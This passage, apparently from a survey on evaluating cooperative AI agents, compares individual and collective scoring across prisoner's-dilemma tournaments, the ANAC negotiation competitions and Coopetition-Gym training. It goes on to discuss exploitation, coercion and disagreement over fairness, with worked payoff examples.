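Rogers and colleagues also tested smaller teams against 18 standard programs, with one move in ten going wrong. The table compares a tournament without a team to one with a leader and four ordinary members. The figures are average points per round, and the group averages are calculated from the published scores:

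| | No team | Team of five added |
|---|---|---|
| Team leader | – | 2.57 |
| Other team members | – | 2.29 |
| Best of the 18 outsiders | 2.41 | 2.22 |
| Average of the 18 outsiders | 2.20 | 2.04 |
| Average of all players | 2.20 | 2.11 |

The leader has the highest individual return, and the team's average of 2.35 is higher than any outsider's score. But the outsiders' scores and the average across all players are both lower than before the team joined. A contest that ranked entries by their effect on everyone's return would not have rewarded this strategy.

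The ordinary members also beat all the outsiders, even though they let their leader exploit them, because the tournament was noisy. An accidental defection can set off a long exchange of retaliation between two tit-for-tat players, whereas teammates who have recognised each other ignore such defections. Without noise, members who sacrifice themselves generally do badly, so the leader's score can be a poor guide to how the rest of the team fared.

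Rapoport and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.45 between points and matches won in the 2004 tournament. The Southampton programs probably account for part of this negative correlation, since they made up 112 of the 223 entries. A program that always defects against strangers will rarely lose a match to them, but it earns few points when they defect back.

### Two prizes in one negotiation contest

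The number of matches won is an odd measure of cooperation, and the 2004 tournament gave a prize only for individual points. The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), held every year since 2010, allows a more direct comparison. Its agents bargain over several issues at once without knowing all of one another's preferences, and each agreement gives every party a utility, usually between 0 and 1. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition 2010–2015* (2015) reports that the contest has awarded separate prizes for individual and joint utility.

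Changing the scoring rule can reorder the other agents without changing the winner. *The Sixth Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC 2015)* (Fujita, Aydoğan and colleagues, 2017) reports that when agents negotiated in threes, Atlas3 had both the highest individual utility and the highest product of the three parties' utilities. Only three of the eight finalists for individual utility also reached the final for the product.

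Two years later, PonPokoAgent won the prize for individual utility and ParsCat2 won the prize for the product of utilities (Aydoğan, Fujita and colleagues, 2021, *ANAC 2017*). Neither agent qualified for the final that the other won. PonPokoAgent chose at random among five ways of lowering its demands, so that opponents could not predict it, and tried to secure a high utility for itself just before the deadline. ParsCat2 looked for offers that were good for both itself and the others. However, the top three agents in ParsCat2's final were almost level, with scores of 0.509, 0.506 and 0.505.

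Because these finals had different line-ups, they don't show exactly how a ranking changes when only the measure changes. The qualifying rounds in 2018 do, since the organisers scored the same negotiations in both ways. The table shows one of three groups, using scores from the organisers' slides, ANAC (2018). Social welfare is the sum of the three parties' utilities, and the last column is calculated from the other two:

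| Agent | Individual utility | Social welfare | Average utility of each partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| meng wan | 0.587 | 1.632 | 0.523 |
| IQSun2018 | 0.583 | 1.759 | 0.588 |
| PonPokoRampage | 0.567 | 1.547 | 0.490 |
| Seto | 0.552 | 1.449 | 0.449 |
| FullAgent | 0.549 | 1.767 | 0.609 |
| Lancelot | 0.518 | 1.534 | 0.508 |
| AgentHerb | 0.492 | 1.854 | 0.681 |

In the first group, AgentHerb ranked last on individual utility and first on social welfare. It earned about a sixth less than meng wan, the leader on individual utility, but each of its partners earned 30% more than meng wan's partners did. The second group also had a different leader on each measure, though the margins were small. In the third group, AgentNP1 led on both measures.

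ANAC (2024) lists ten finalists with their individual advantage and their "Nash optimality", a joint measure. Shochan won both prizes, but CARCAgent came eighth on individual advantage and second on Nash optimality. The best individual score was 59% higher than the worst, compared with a difference of only 7% on Nash optimality. According to *A Baseline for Non Linear Bilateral Negotiations*, later tests of the five strongest entries from the 2014 contest gave a similar result. Gangster had the highest individual utility, but all five had almost the same social welfare. When joint scores are this close, a large change in rank may mean little.

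Even the ranking on a single measure can depend on how the evaluator combines the results. Renting (2025), in *Learning in automated negotiation*, analysed the 2022 contest, in which agents could learn from earlier meetings with the same opponent. On average, the agents that learned scored clearly higher than the others. But a simple strategy that learned nothing came out best in a game-theoretic analysis, because no agent could gain by switching away from it if all the others used it. Renting concludes that ranking by average score is not robust enough and that there is no clear alternative. In the Concordia Contest, different voting rules similarly gave different rankings.

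The difficulty extends to language models. Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation Through Scoreable Games*, repeated an existing negotiation benchmark with more models and extra metrics and found the comparison between models ambiguous.

### Retraining under a different reward

In all these contests, the agents' behaviour was already fixed when the organisers calculated the scores. Pant and Yu (2026) instead trained the same 16 learning algorithms under three different rewards. They used seven random seeds for each algorithm and reward on every one of the 20 games in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, a package released in May 2026. The games are based on business relationships that mix cooperation and competition, and in each game an agent repeatedly chooses how much of a budget to put into cooperating.

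If $\pi_i$ is agent $i$'s own payoff and there are $N$ agents, the three rewards are

$$U_i^{\text{private}}=\pi_i, \qquad U_i^{\text{integrated}}=\pi_i+\sum_{j\neq i}D_{ij}\,\pi_j, \qquad U_i^{\text{cooperative}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\pi_j$$

The weight $D_{ij}$, between 0 and 1, represents how much agent $i$ depends on agent $j$, and it can differ from $D_{ji}$. In a game based on a joint venture for making LCD panels, Sony's weight on Samsung's payoff is 0.86 and Samsung's weight on Sony's is 0.64, because Sony relied on Samsung's factories more than Samsung relied on Sony.

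Suppose a move raises Sony's payoff by 10 points and lowers Samsung's by 11. Under the private reward, the move is worth 10 to Sony. Under the integrated reward, it is worth $10-0.86\times11$, or about 0.5, so Sony should still make it. Under the cooperative reward, it is worth −0.5, so Sony should not. The game's rules and payoffs are the same in all three cases.

Pant and Yu compare two classes of algorithm. With independent learning, each agent learns separately. With centralised training, agents share information while they learn but act separately afterwards. One of the games is based on Apple's App Store and has three agents: Apple, a leading developer and a marginal one. These are the results for the best algorithm in each class:

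| Reward in the App Store game | Best independent learner compared with best centralised method | Leading class |
|---|---|---|
| Private | +8.1% | Independent |
| Integrated | −1.7% | Centralised |
| Cooperative | −3.5% | Centralised |

One passage in the paper states the opposite direction, but the paper's table and figure agree with these numbers. The leader changed between private and integrated reward in 11 of the 20 games, in 9 of them in the same direction as here. Someone who chose an algorithm from a ranking under one reward could therefore easily choose the wrong class for an application that uses another.

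The gaps between centralised methods and independent learners are often small. Pant and Yu also compared the two classes under the integrated reward across four groups of five games. Centralised methods led by about 5% in one group, and independent learners led by 8% and 12% in two others. In the group that includes the App Store game, centralised methods led by 3%, but this was within the margin of error. A 1.7% lead in a single game from that group is therefore weak evidence that centralised training is better there. One independent learner, ISAC, ranked among the top three algorithms in all four groups, so not every ranking was fragile.

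Pant and Yu seem to measure returns in whichever reward the agents trained on, so the scoring changes along with the training. If so, the leader could change even if the agents behaved exactly the same way under both rewards. To separate the effect of training from the effect of scoring, researchers would have to score every trained group on all three rewards. The SocialJax experiments described earlier avoided this problem by always comparing collective returns, and the training reward still made a large difference.

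In a game based on the volunteers who maintain the Apache web server, three related algorithms diverged in every run under the integrated and cooperative rewards, meaning that their training ended in undefined numbers. Each algorithm had 13 runs under each reward. Under the private reward, 35 of their 39 runs succeeded. Pant and Yu leave failed runs out of the rankings, so the rankings under different rewards don't always cover the same algorithms. They haven't established whether the failures come from counting partners' payoffs or from the larger numbers that result.

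The games are also highly simplified. An agent can choose only how much to cooperate, and can't undercut a rival's price or sabotage its work. Sixteen of the 20 games don't represent a particular historical case. For the other four, Pant and Yu set the weights from their own reading of the historical record and checked the results against a scoring sheet. The App Store game got 48 out of 55 points. They say these four cases show that such games can be fitted to real relationships, and are not predictions.

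### Where the measures agree

Five of the re-scorings above compare an agent's own return with a joint measure on the same set of matches. The leader changed in two of them. The table gives the rank correlations, calculated from the published scores:

| Contest | Agents | Joint measure | Same leader? | Rank correlation with own return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axelrod's first tournament | 15 | Sum | Yes | 0.89 |
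| Negotiation 2018, first group | 7 | Sum | No | −0.21 |
| Negotiation 2018, second group | 7 | Sum | No | 0.36 |
| Negotiation 2018, third group | 6 | Sum | Yes | 0.60 |
| Negotiation 2024, finalists | 10 | Nash optimality | Yes | 0.47 |

These groups are small, so the individual correlations are rough. The negotiation contest may also exaggerate the disagreement, because entrants knew about both prizes and could build an agent for either. Even when the leader stays the same, other agents can move far in the ranking, as CARCAgent did.

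The two rankings agree when agents that earn more for themselves also tend to leave their partners with more. The rank correlation between an agent's own points and its partners' points was 0.46 in Axelrod's tournament and −0.32 in the first negotiation group of 2018.

Joss ranked last on collective return and 12th on its own return. Retaliation helps explain the difference, since it means that exploitation lowers both sides' payoffs, as in the earlier example with grim players.

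In bargaining, as in the apple example, a failed deal hurts everyone, but a better price for one party is a worse price for another. The measures can therefore rank a weak agent the same way but rank stronger agents differently. ATeamAgent, for example, came last on both measures in the third group of 2018. The measures also diverge when partners don't retaliate, as with the unconditional cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, and when one player's gain comes out of another's share, as with the captured walls in Territory.

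## Which idea of cooperation does each metric build in?

When two measures rank agents differently, the right ranking depends on what the evaluator thinks a cooperative agent should do, and playing more games won't settle that. Collective return is the natural measure if the agent should give weight to everyone's welfare. If the agent should serve its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) while securing mutual gains, the natural measure is its own payoff when it plays with varied partners.

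The division is older than today's benchmarks. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, complained that researchers often left their goals unstated, which made results hard to compare. They identified five goals, two of which concern how agents ought to learn. In the first, a designer controls every agent and judges them by the value of their joint policy. In the second, a designer controls only one agent and wants it to earn a high reward among a chosen class of opponents.

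### The case for everyone's welfare

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes problems of cooperation as situations where agents could improve their joint welfare but can't easily do so. On that definition, a score that leaves out some agents can't show whether the group has solved the problem. Some training methods build in the same idea. For example, the method in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) adjusts learning to reconcile each agent's own return with the collective return, which the paper defines as the average over all players.

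Individual payoffs can also be a bad guide when agents want almost the same thing as everyone else. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give an example in which two agents each provide half of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 7. The public cares only about the quality of the whole service, which equals the lower of the two choices. Each agent's payoff is that quality plus a bonus of 4 points if it chose the lower quality, or 2 points if both chose the same.

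| Choices | Quality of the service | Payoffs | Collective return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 7 | 7 | 9 and 9 | 18 |
| 6 and 7 | 6 | 10 and 6 | 16 |
| 5 and 6 | 5 | 9 and 5 | 14 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 2 and 2 | 4 |

When both choose 7, either agent gains a point by dropping to 6. The other then does best by dropping to 5, and so on until both choose zero, the only equilibrium. Individual payoff therefore gives an agent a higher score for undercutting a good partner. Collective return is always twice the quality plus 4, so it ranks outcomes by quality, as the public would.

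Agents that perform well individually can perform badly as a group, and testing them one at a time may not reveal this. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which nine agents each chose which service to send a request to. Each agent also received a number as an extra input. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number, and in others each saw a different one, but the full set of numbers was the same in both conditions. In two of the models, agents chose each service about equally often in both conditions, yet the groups completed markedly different amounts of work. Sharing a number made the agents more likely to choose the same service at the same time, a pattern that can't be detected from one agent's choices.

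Defenders of the other view reply that the remedy is to change the game. *Institutional AI* (2026) starts from the same gap between individual incentives and the best collective outcome, and argues for institutions that alter agents' payoffs. In the service example, cutting the bonus from 4 points to 1 would stop agents from undercutting each other. If both chose 7, each would get 7.5 points, and an agent that dropped to 6 would get only 7. This would make the good outcome stable but wouldn't guarantee that the agents reach it, because two agents that both choose zero would also have no reason to move, since raising one half of the service improves nothing.

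Collective return also counts only the players' payoffs. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that people generally want firms to compete on price, so cooperation between pricing algorithms can be a problem. If the sellers are the only players, a cartel raises their collective return at the expense of customers, whose losses the score leaves out. An evaluator who wants to measure everyone's welfare has to include everyone affected as players, or at least add their payoffs to the sum.

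### The case for serving a principal

People mostly use agents to get things done for themselves. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) gives the examples of improving a CV, competing for a job or a college place, and getting tickets to a popular event. Each of these may disadvantage somebody else. If being cooperative means standing aside for a more deserving applicant, few applicants will use a cooperative agent, so it will bring little benefit outside the laboratory even if it scores highly there.

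On this view, an agent can be cooperative without being selfless. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds with $10,000 each. Both value a dollar spent on global warming at 2 units. Each values a dollar spent cleaning its own town's streets at 3 units and, in the simplest reading, doesn't care about the other town. If both clean their streets, each fund gets 30,000 units. If both give to climate charities, each gets 40,000, because it values the other's donation too. But if one cleans its streets while the other gives to climate charities, the first gets 50,000 and the second gets 20,000.

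This is a prisoner's dilemma, but the funds can agree to both donate by making each donation conditional on the other, even if neither cares about the other's town. An agent that arranged such a deal would raise its principal's payoff by a third, and the individual payoff metric would include the whole gain.

Serving a principal can also mean giving something up for a while. Shoham and colleagues use the following repeated game, in which the first player chooses a row and the second a column:

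| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down always gives the first player 1 point more than Up. But a second player who expects Down will choose Left, which gives the first player 2 points and the second 1. If the first player keeps choosing Up, they teach an attentive partner to choose Right, which is better for both, with 3 points for the first player and 2 for the second. A test with a partner who always chooses Left would count the same behaviour as a mistake, so "varied partners" has to include some who respond to what the agent does.

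The Concordia Contest's organisers come closest to turning this view into a benchmark. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, they say that a good agent's pattern of cooperation should resist uncooperative strategies, stay stable where possible, and change only when there is a better pattern to adopt. A self-interested agent could want all three of these properties.

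The argument from deployment is weaker, though, because users aren't the only people who decide which agents to deploy. A company that runs a marketplace, or a regulator, may be able to require agents to consider other people. Users might prefer such a rule if it also applied to everyone else's agents, just as the two funds would prefer a binding agreement to choosing separately.

Dafoe and colleagues distinguish the perspective of an individual trying to cooperate with others from that of a planner trying to improve a population's welfare, and say that any cooperative situation benefits from both. They also take agents' basic preferences as given. They treat making an agent want what its user wants as a separate problem, and see the central problem of cooperative AI as how several principals with different preferences can get along. Their definition is about joint welfare, but it doesn't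 require each agent to value everybody equally.

### Exploitation and coercion

An agent that cares about everyone may be easy to exploit, as most of the language models in Welfare Diplomacy were. Mukobi and colleagues set the game's highest possible welfare score using a fixed policy that disbands all units at the end of the first year, so that score doesn't depend on how the players would respond to an attack.

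An agent can aim at the general welfare without cooperating with everyone. The learning algorithm approximate Markov tit-for-tat trains a cooperative policy to maximise the players' total return and a separate policy to punish. It switches to the punishing policy when the other player stops cooperating, which makes it hard to exploit.

Collective return can fail to reflect the value of such an agent. In the four-player prisoner's dilemma, it was higher when an agent cooperated with fixed defectors than when it defended against them. Collective return is therefore a poor measure of even the first idea of cooperation unless the test includes partners who can learn that defecting doesn't benefit them.

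The second idea has a similar problem with coercion. In *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues recall the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a house sale. The buyer's agent is authorized to pay at most $16,000, and the board that could raise the limit won't meet for months. If the seller knows this and hasn't made a similar commitment, the buyer wins. But if the seller has already committed to $19,000, there is no sale. Being able to make credible commitments helps people to keep agreements, but also to force a better price out of someone else. Trivedi and colleagues make the same point about commitments to peace and to threats.

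Giving in to a threat can look like a mutual gain when compared with having the threat carried out. Suppose an agent threatens to destroy goods worth 10 points to their owner unless the owner hands over 4 points. If the owner complies, both are better off than if the agent destroys the goods and gets nothing, but the owner is 4 points worse off than if the agent had never appeared. A high individual payoff doesn't distinguish this from a useful trade.

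Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge the danger but suggest that broad increases in cooperative skill will tend to help overall. They argue that the benefits of cooperation add up, whereas improvements in coercion largely cancel out when both sides make them, as when two chess players train equally hard. This argument depends on the skills spreading widely, so it applies poorly when one company's agent is much better at bargaining than the people it deals with. A leaderboard based on individual payoff would reward that advantage.

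They also suggest looking for skills that help more with cooperation than with coercion. One may be communicating through messages that don't lower the sender's payoff, because a listener who doesn't benefit can ignore them. Another may be making contracts that need everybody's consent. These skills would be useful to test separately, since neither an agent's own payoff nor the group's total payoff shows which skills produced it.

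### When agents disagree about what is cooperative

Both ideas are easiest to apply when there is only one cooperative outcome, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) argue that many real situations have several, and that the parties disagree about which is best. If two companies each train an agent to bargain fairly but have different ideas of fairness, the agents could fail to reach a deal that both companies wanted.

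Their example is a version of the game Bach or Stravinsky. Two players want to go to the same concert. If both choose Bach, the first gets 4 points and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. When they play repeatedly, they can also take turns, which gives them an average of 3 and 1.5. (Nash welfare appears here as a product, which gives the same ranking as the geometric mean.)

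| Agreement | Payoffs | Sum | Nash welfare | Worst-off player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Bach | 4 and 1 | **5** | 4 | 1 |
| Take turns | 3 and 1.5 | 4.5 | **4.5** | 1.5 |
| Always Stravinsky | 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 | **2** |

Each of the three measures ranks a different agreement highest, and none of these agreements is better for both players than another. This doesn't mean that any demand can be justified. Given a choice between payoffs of 15 and 10 and payoffs of 1 and 11, the second player might prefer 1 and 11, but no impartial welfare function would favour it. And if the concert game paid 3 and 2 for Bach and 2 and 3 for Stravinsky, taking turns would be the obvious compromise. The choice is difficult when the options are lopsided and each can be defended on a reasonable principle.

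Economists have tried to choose between welfare functions by asking what properties such a function should have. One is that changing the units of a player's payoffs shouldn't change the decision. Nash welfare has this property but the sum doesn't, as the earlier example of doubled rewards showed. The worst-off player's return doesn't have it either, because doubling all the second player's points makes taking turns the best outcome for the worst-off player.

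Another property is that improving one option shouldn't make anyone worse off. Suppose Bach had originally given the first player only 2.5 points instead of 4. Stravinsky, which gives the second player 2, would then rank highest on all three measures. When the first player's payoff for Bach rises to 4, Bach ranks highest by the sum, which gives the second player one point less than Stravinsky. Taking turns ranks highest by Nash welfare, which gives the second player half a point less. Stravinsky still ranks highest only by the worst-off player's return. Someone who cares about both properties has a reason to reject each of the three measures.

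Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when agents with different principles meet. They trained some agents with tit-for-tat based on the sum, and others with tit-for-tat based on the sum minus a penalty for inequality. These are the average payoffs from their working draft for agents from separate training runs:

| Principles of the two agents | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Both use the sum | 3.87 | 0.97 |
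| Both penalise inequality | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Two agents with different principles earned nothing together, even though each had learned to cooperate. Agents with no explicit principle also did worse with partners they hadn't trained with. Under LOLA, a method in which each agent accounts for how its partner will learn, partners trained together earned 2.69 and 1.34 on average, while partners from separate runs earned 1.30 and 0.70. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, however, separately trained LOLA agents cooperated reliably.

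*Same Method, Different Task* (2026) argues for training agents in mixed-motive games because "cooperation is only interesting when defection pays." The concert game is a counterexample. No agent can gain by going to a different concert, so none has an incentive to defect, yet the agents fail to cooperate because they have conflicting ideas of how to do it.

Stastny and colleagues' remedy is a flexible agent with a list of acceptable principles. If its partner seems to be following a different principle, the agent picks again from the list, and it punishes only behaviour it recognises as defection. They tested this in a grid game where players must act together to collect some coins, which benefits one player more than the other. On a scale where 1 is the best possible result, two inflexible agents with clashing principles scored 0.12. Making one of them flexible raised the score to 0.69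 or 0.91, depending on which one. When the two inflexible agents swapped roles, they scored 0.92, perhaps because each was then willing to accept the arrangement that favoured the other.

A flexible agent, which accepts either principle, will end up following its partner's principle if the partner accepts only one. Stubborn agents can therefore take advantage of flexible ones, which gives developers a reason to make their agents stubborn.

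Stastny and colleagues also show that this conflict isn't just a weakness of their algorithm. Suppose the first player holds out for Bach and the second for Stravinsky, and each policy is part of an equilibrium with a partner that wants the same concert. The first player can then get at most 2 points from the clash, which is what it would earn in a Stravinsky pair. If holding out for Bach earned more against a Stravinsky player, the first player in that pair would gain by switching, so the pair wouldn't be in equilibrium. By the same reasoning, the second player can get at most 1, its payoff in a Bach pair. An agent that does better than this across different partners must give up some protection against exploitation.

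### What combined measures leave open

Because neither focal return nor collective return is enough, Trivedi and colleagues suggest also reporting background return. In the four-player prisoner's dilemma, this rules out always defecting. The in-group policy does at least as well as always defecting on both focal and background return when the background players cooperate, and always cooperating does at least as well when they defect. But when the background players cooperate, the evaluator still has to choose between an outcome where each side gets 9 points and one where the focal players get 13 and the background players get 3.

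A weighted average would make the choice automatic, but no fixed weight gives a sensible result in this game. Let $w$ be the weight on background return and $1-w$ the weight on focal return. With cooperative background players, cooperating with everyone beats the in-group policy if

$$9>13(1-w)+3w, \quad\text{or}\quad w>0.4$$

With background players who defect, it beats the in-group policy if

$$3(1-w)+11w>5(1-w)+3w, \quad\text{or}\quad w>0.2$$

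A weight below 0.2 rewards defecting on all outsiders, and a weight above 0.4 rewards cooperating with everybody, including defectors. A weight between 0.2 and 0.4 rewards defecting on cooperators and cooperating with defectors. No weight rewards an agent for treating outsiders as they treat others, because when the other player defects, cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by less and raises the other player's by more.

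Another approach is to rank agents by focal return but require that no background player ends up worse off than under a stated baseline. The result then depends on the baseline. The in-group policy gives each background player 3 points, whether they cooperate or defect. These are the returns to compare that with:

| Baseline | Background players who cooperate | Background players who defect |
|---|---|---|
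| The focal players are absent | 3 | 1 |
| More background players of the same kind take their seats | 9 | 3 |
| Unconditional cooperators take their seats | 9 | 11 |

With the first baseline, an agent can defect on cooperators and still pass, because its victims get nothing from the extra games and so lose nothing. With the third, an agent fails if it defends itself against defectors. The second baseline works well here because it rules out defecting on cooperators but allows defecting on defectors. The best agent that passes is therefore one that reciprocates.

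A baseline set by how background players treat one another wouldn't work as well in every setting. If they treat one another badly, it sets a low standard for how others must treat them. In bargaining, a seller who gets a slightly better price than usual leaves the buyer worse off than the baseline, and when several people apply for one job, somebody has to lose. The evaluator therefore has to decide which losses are part of fair competition. Threats also need care, because the baseline must describe what would have happened without the threat.

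Protecting every background player also creates a statistical problem. Suppose an agent has no effect on any of 20 background players, and the evaluator tests each one with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. The evaluator can require stronger evidence of harm, but will then miss more real cases.

Cross-play and exploitability tests address a different weakness, which is that copies of an agent can do well together without being able to deal with other agents. Shoham and colleagues describe an early set of such requirements. An agent should earn nearly the best possible payoff against a chosen class of opponents, do well in self-play, and earn nearly as much against any other opponent as it could guarantee itself against the most hostile one.

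Even agents that meet all of these requirements may fail to cooperate. In the concert game, the first player can guarantee an average of 1.33 points by choosing Bach at random a third of the time, and the second can guarantee 0.67 by choosing it two-thirds of the time. Suppose one agent insists on Bach, the other insists on Stravinsky, and both use these safe strategies when they can't agree. Each can do well with copies of itself and with partners who give way, and neither is easy to exploit. But when paired, they get only 1.33 and 0.67, less than each would get from any of the three agreements. The requirements rule out this failure only if the chosen class of opponents includes agents with other ideas of fairness.

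The evaluator's choice of partners also determines whether the test rewards stubbornness or compromise. Suppose a first player who holds out for Bach scores 4 with a flexible partner and 0 with one who insists on Stravinsky, while a more accommodating player scores 3 and 2, respectively. Holding out then has the higher average if fewer than a third of the partners are stubborn.

Stastny and colleagues try to avoid favouring one idea of fairness in their scoring. They score each outcome on several welfare functions, as a fraction of the best possible value for each, and keep the highest score. Two agents therefore score 1 for any agreement that is optimal under at least one function. The evaluator still has to choose the functions. If the list contains only the sum and the worst-off player's return, always choosing Bach and always choosing Stravinsky both score 1, while taking turns scores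 0.9. Adding Nash welfare raises the score for taking turns to 1.
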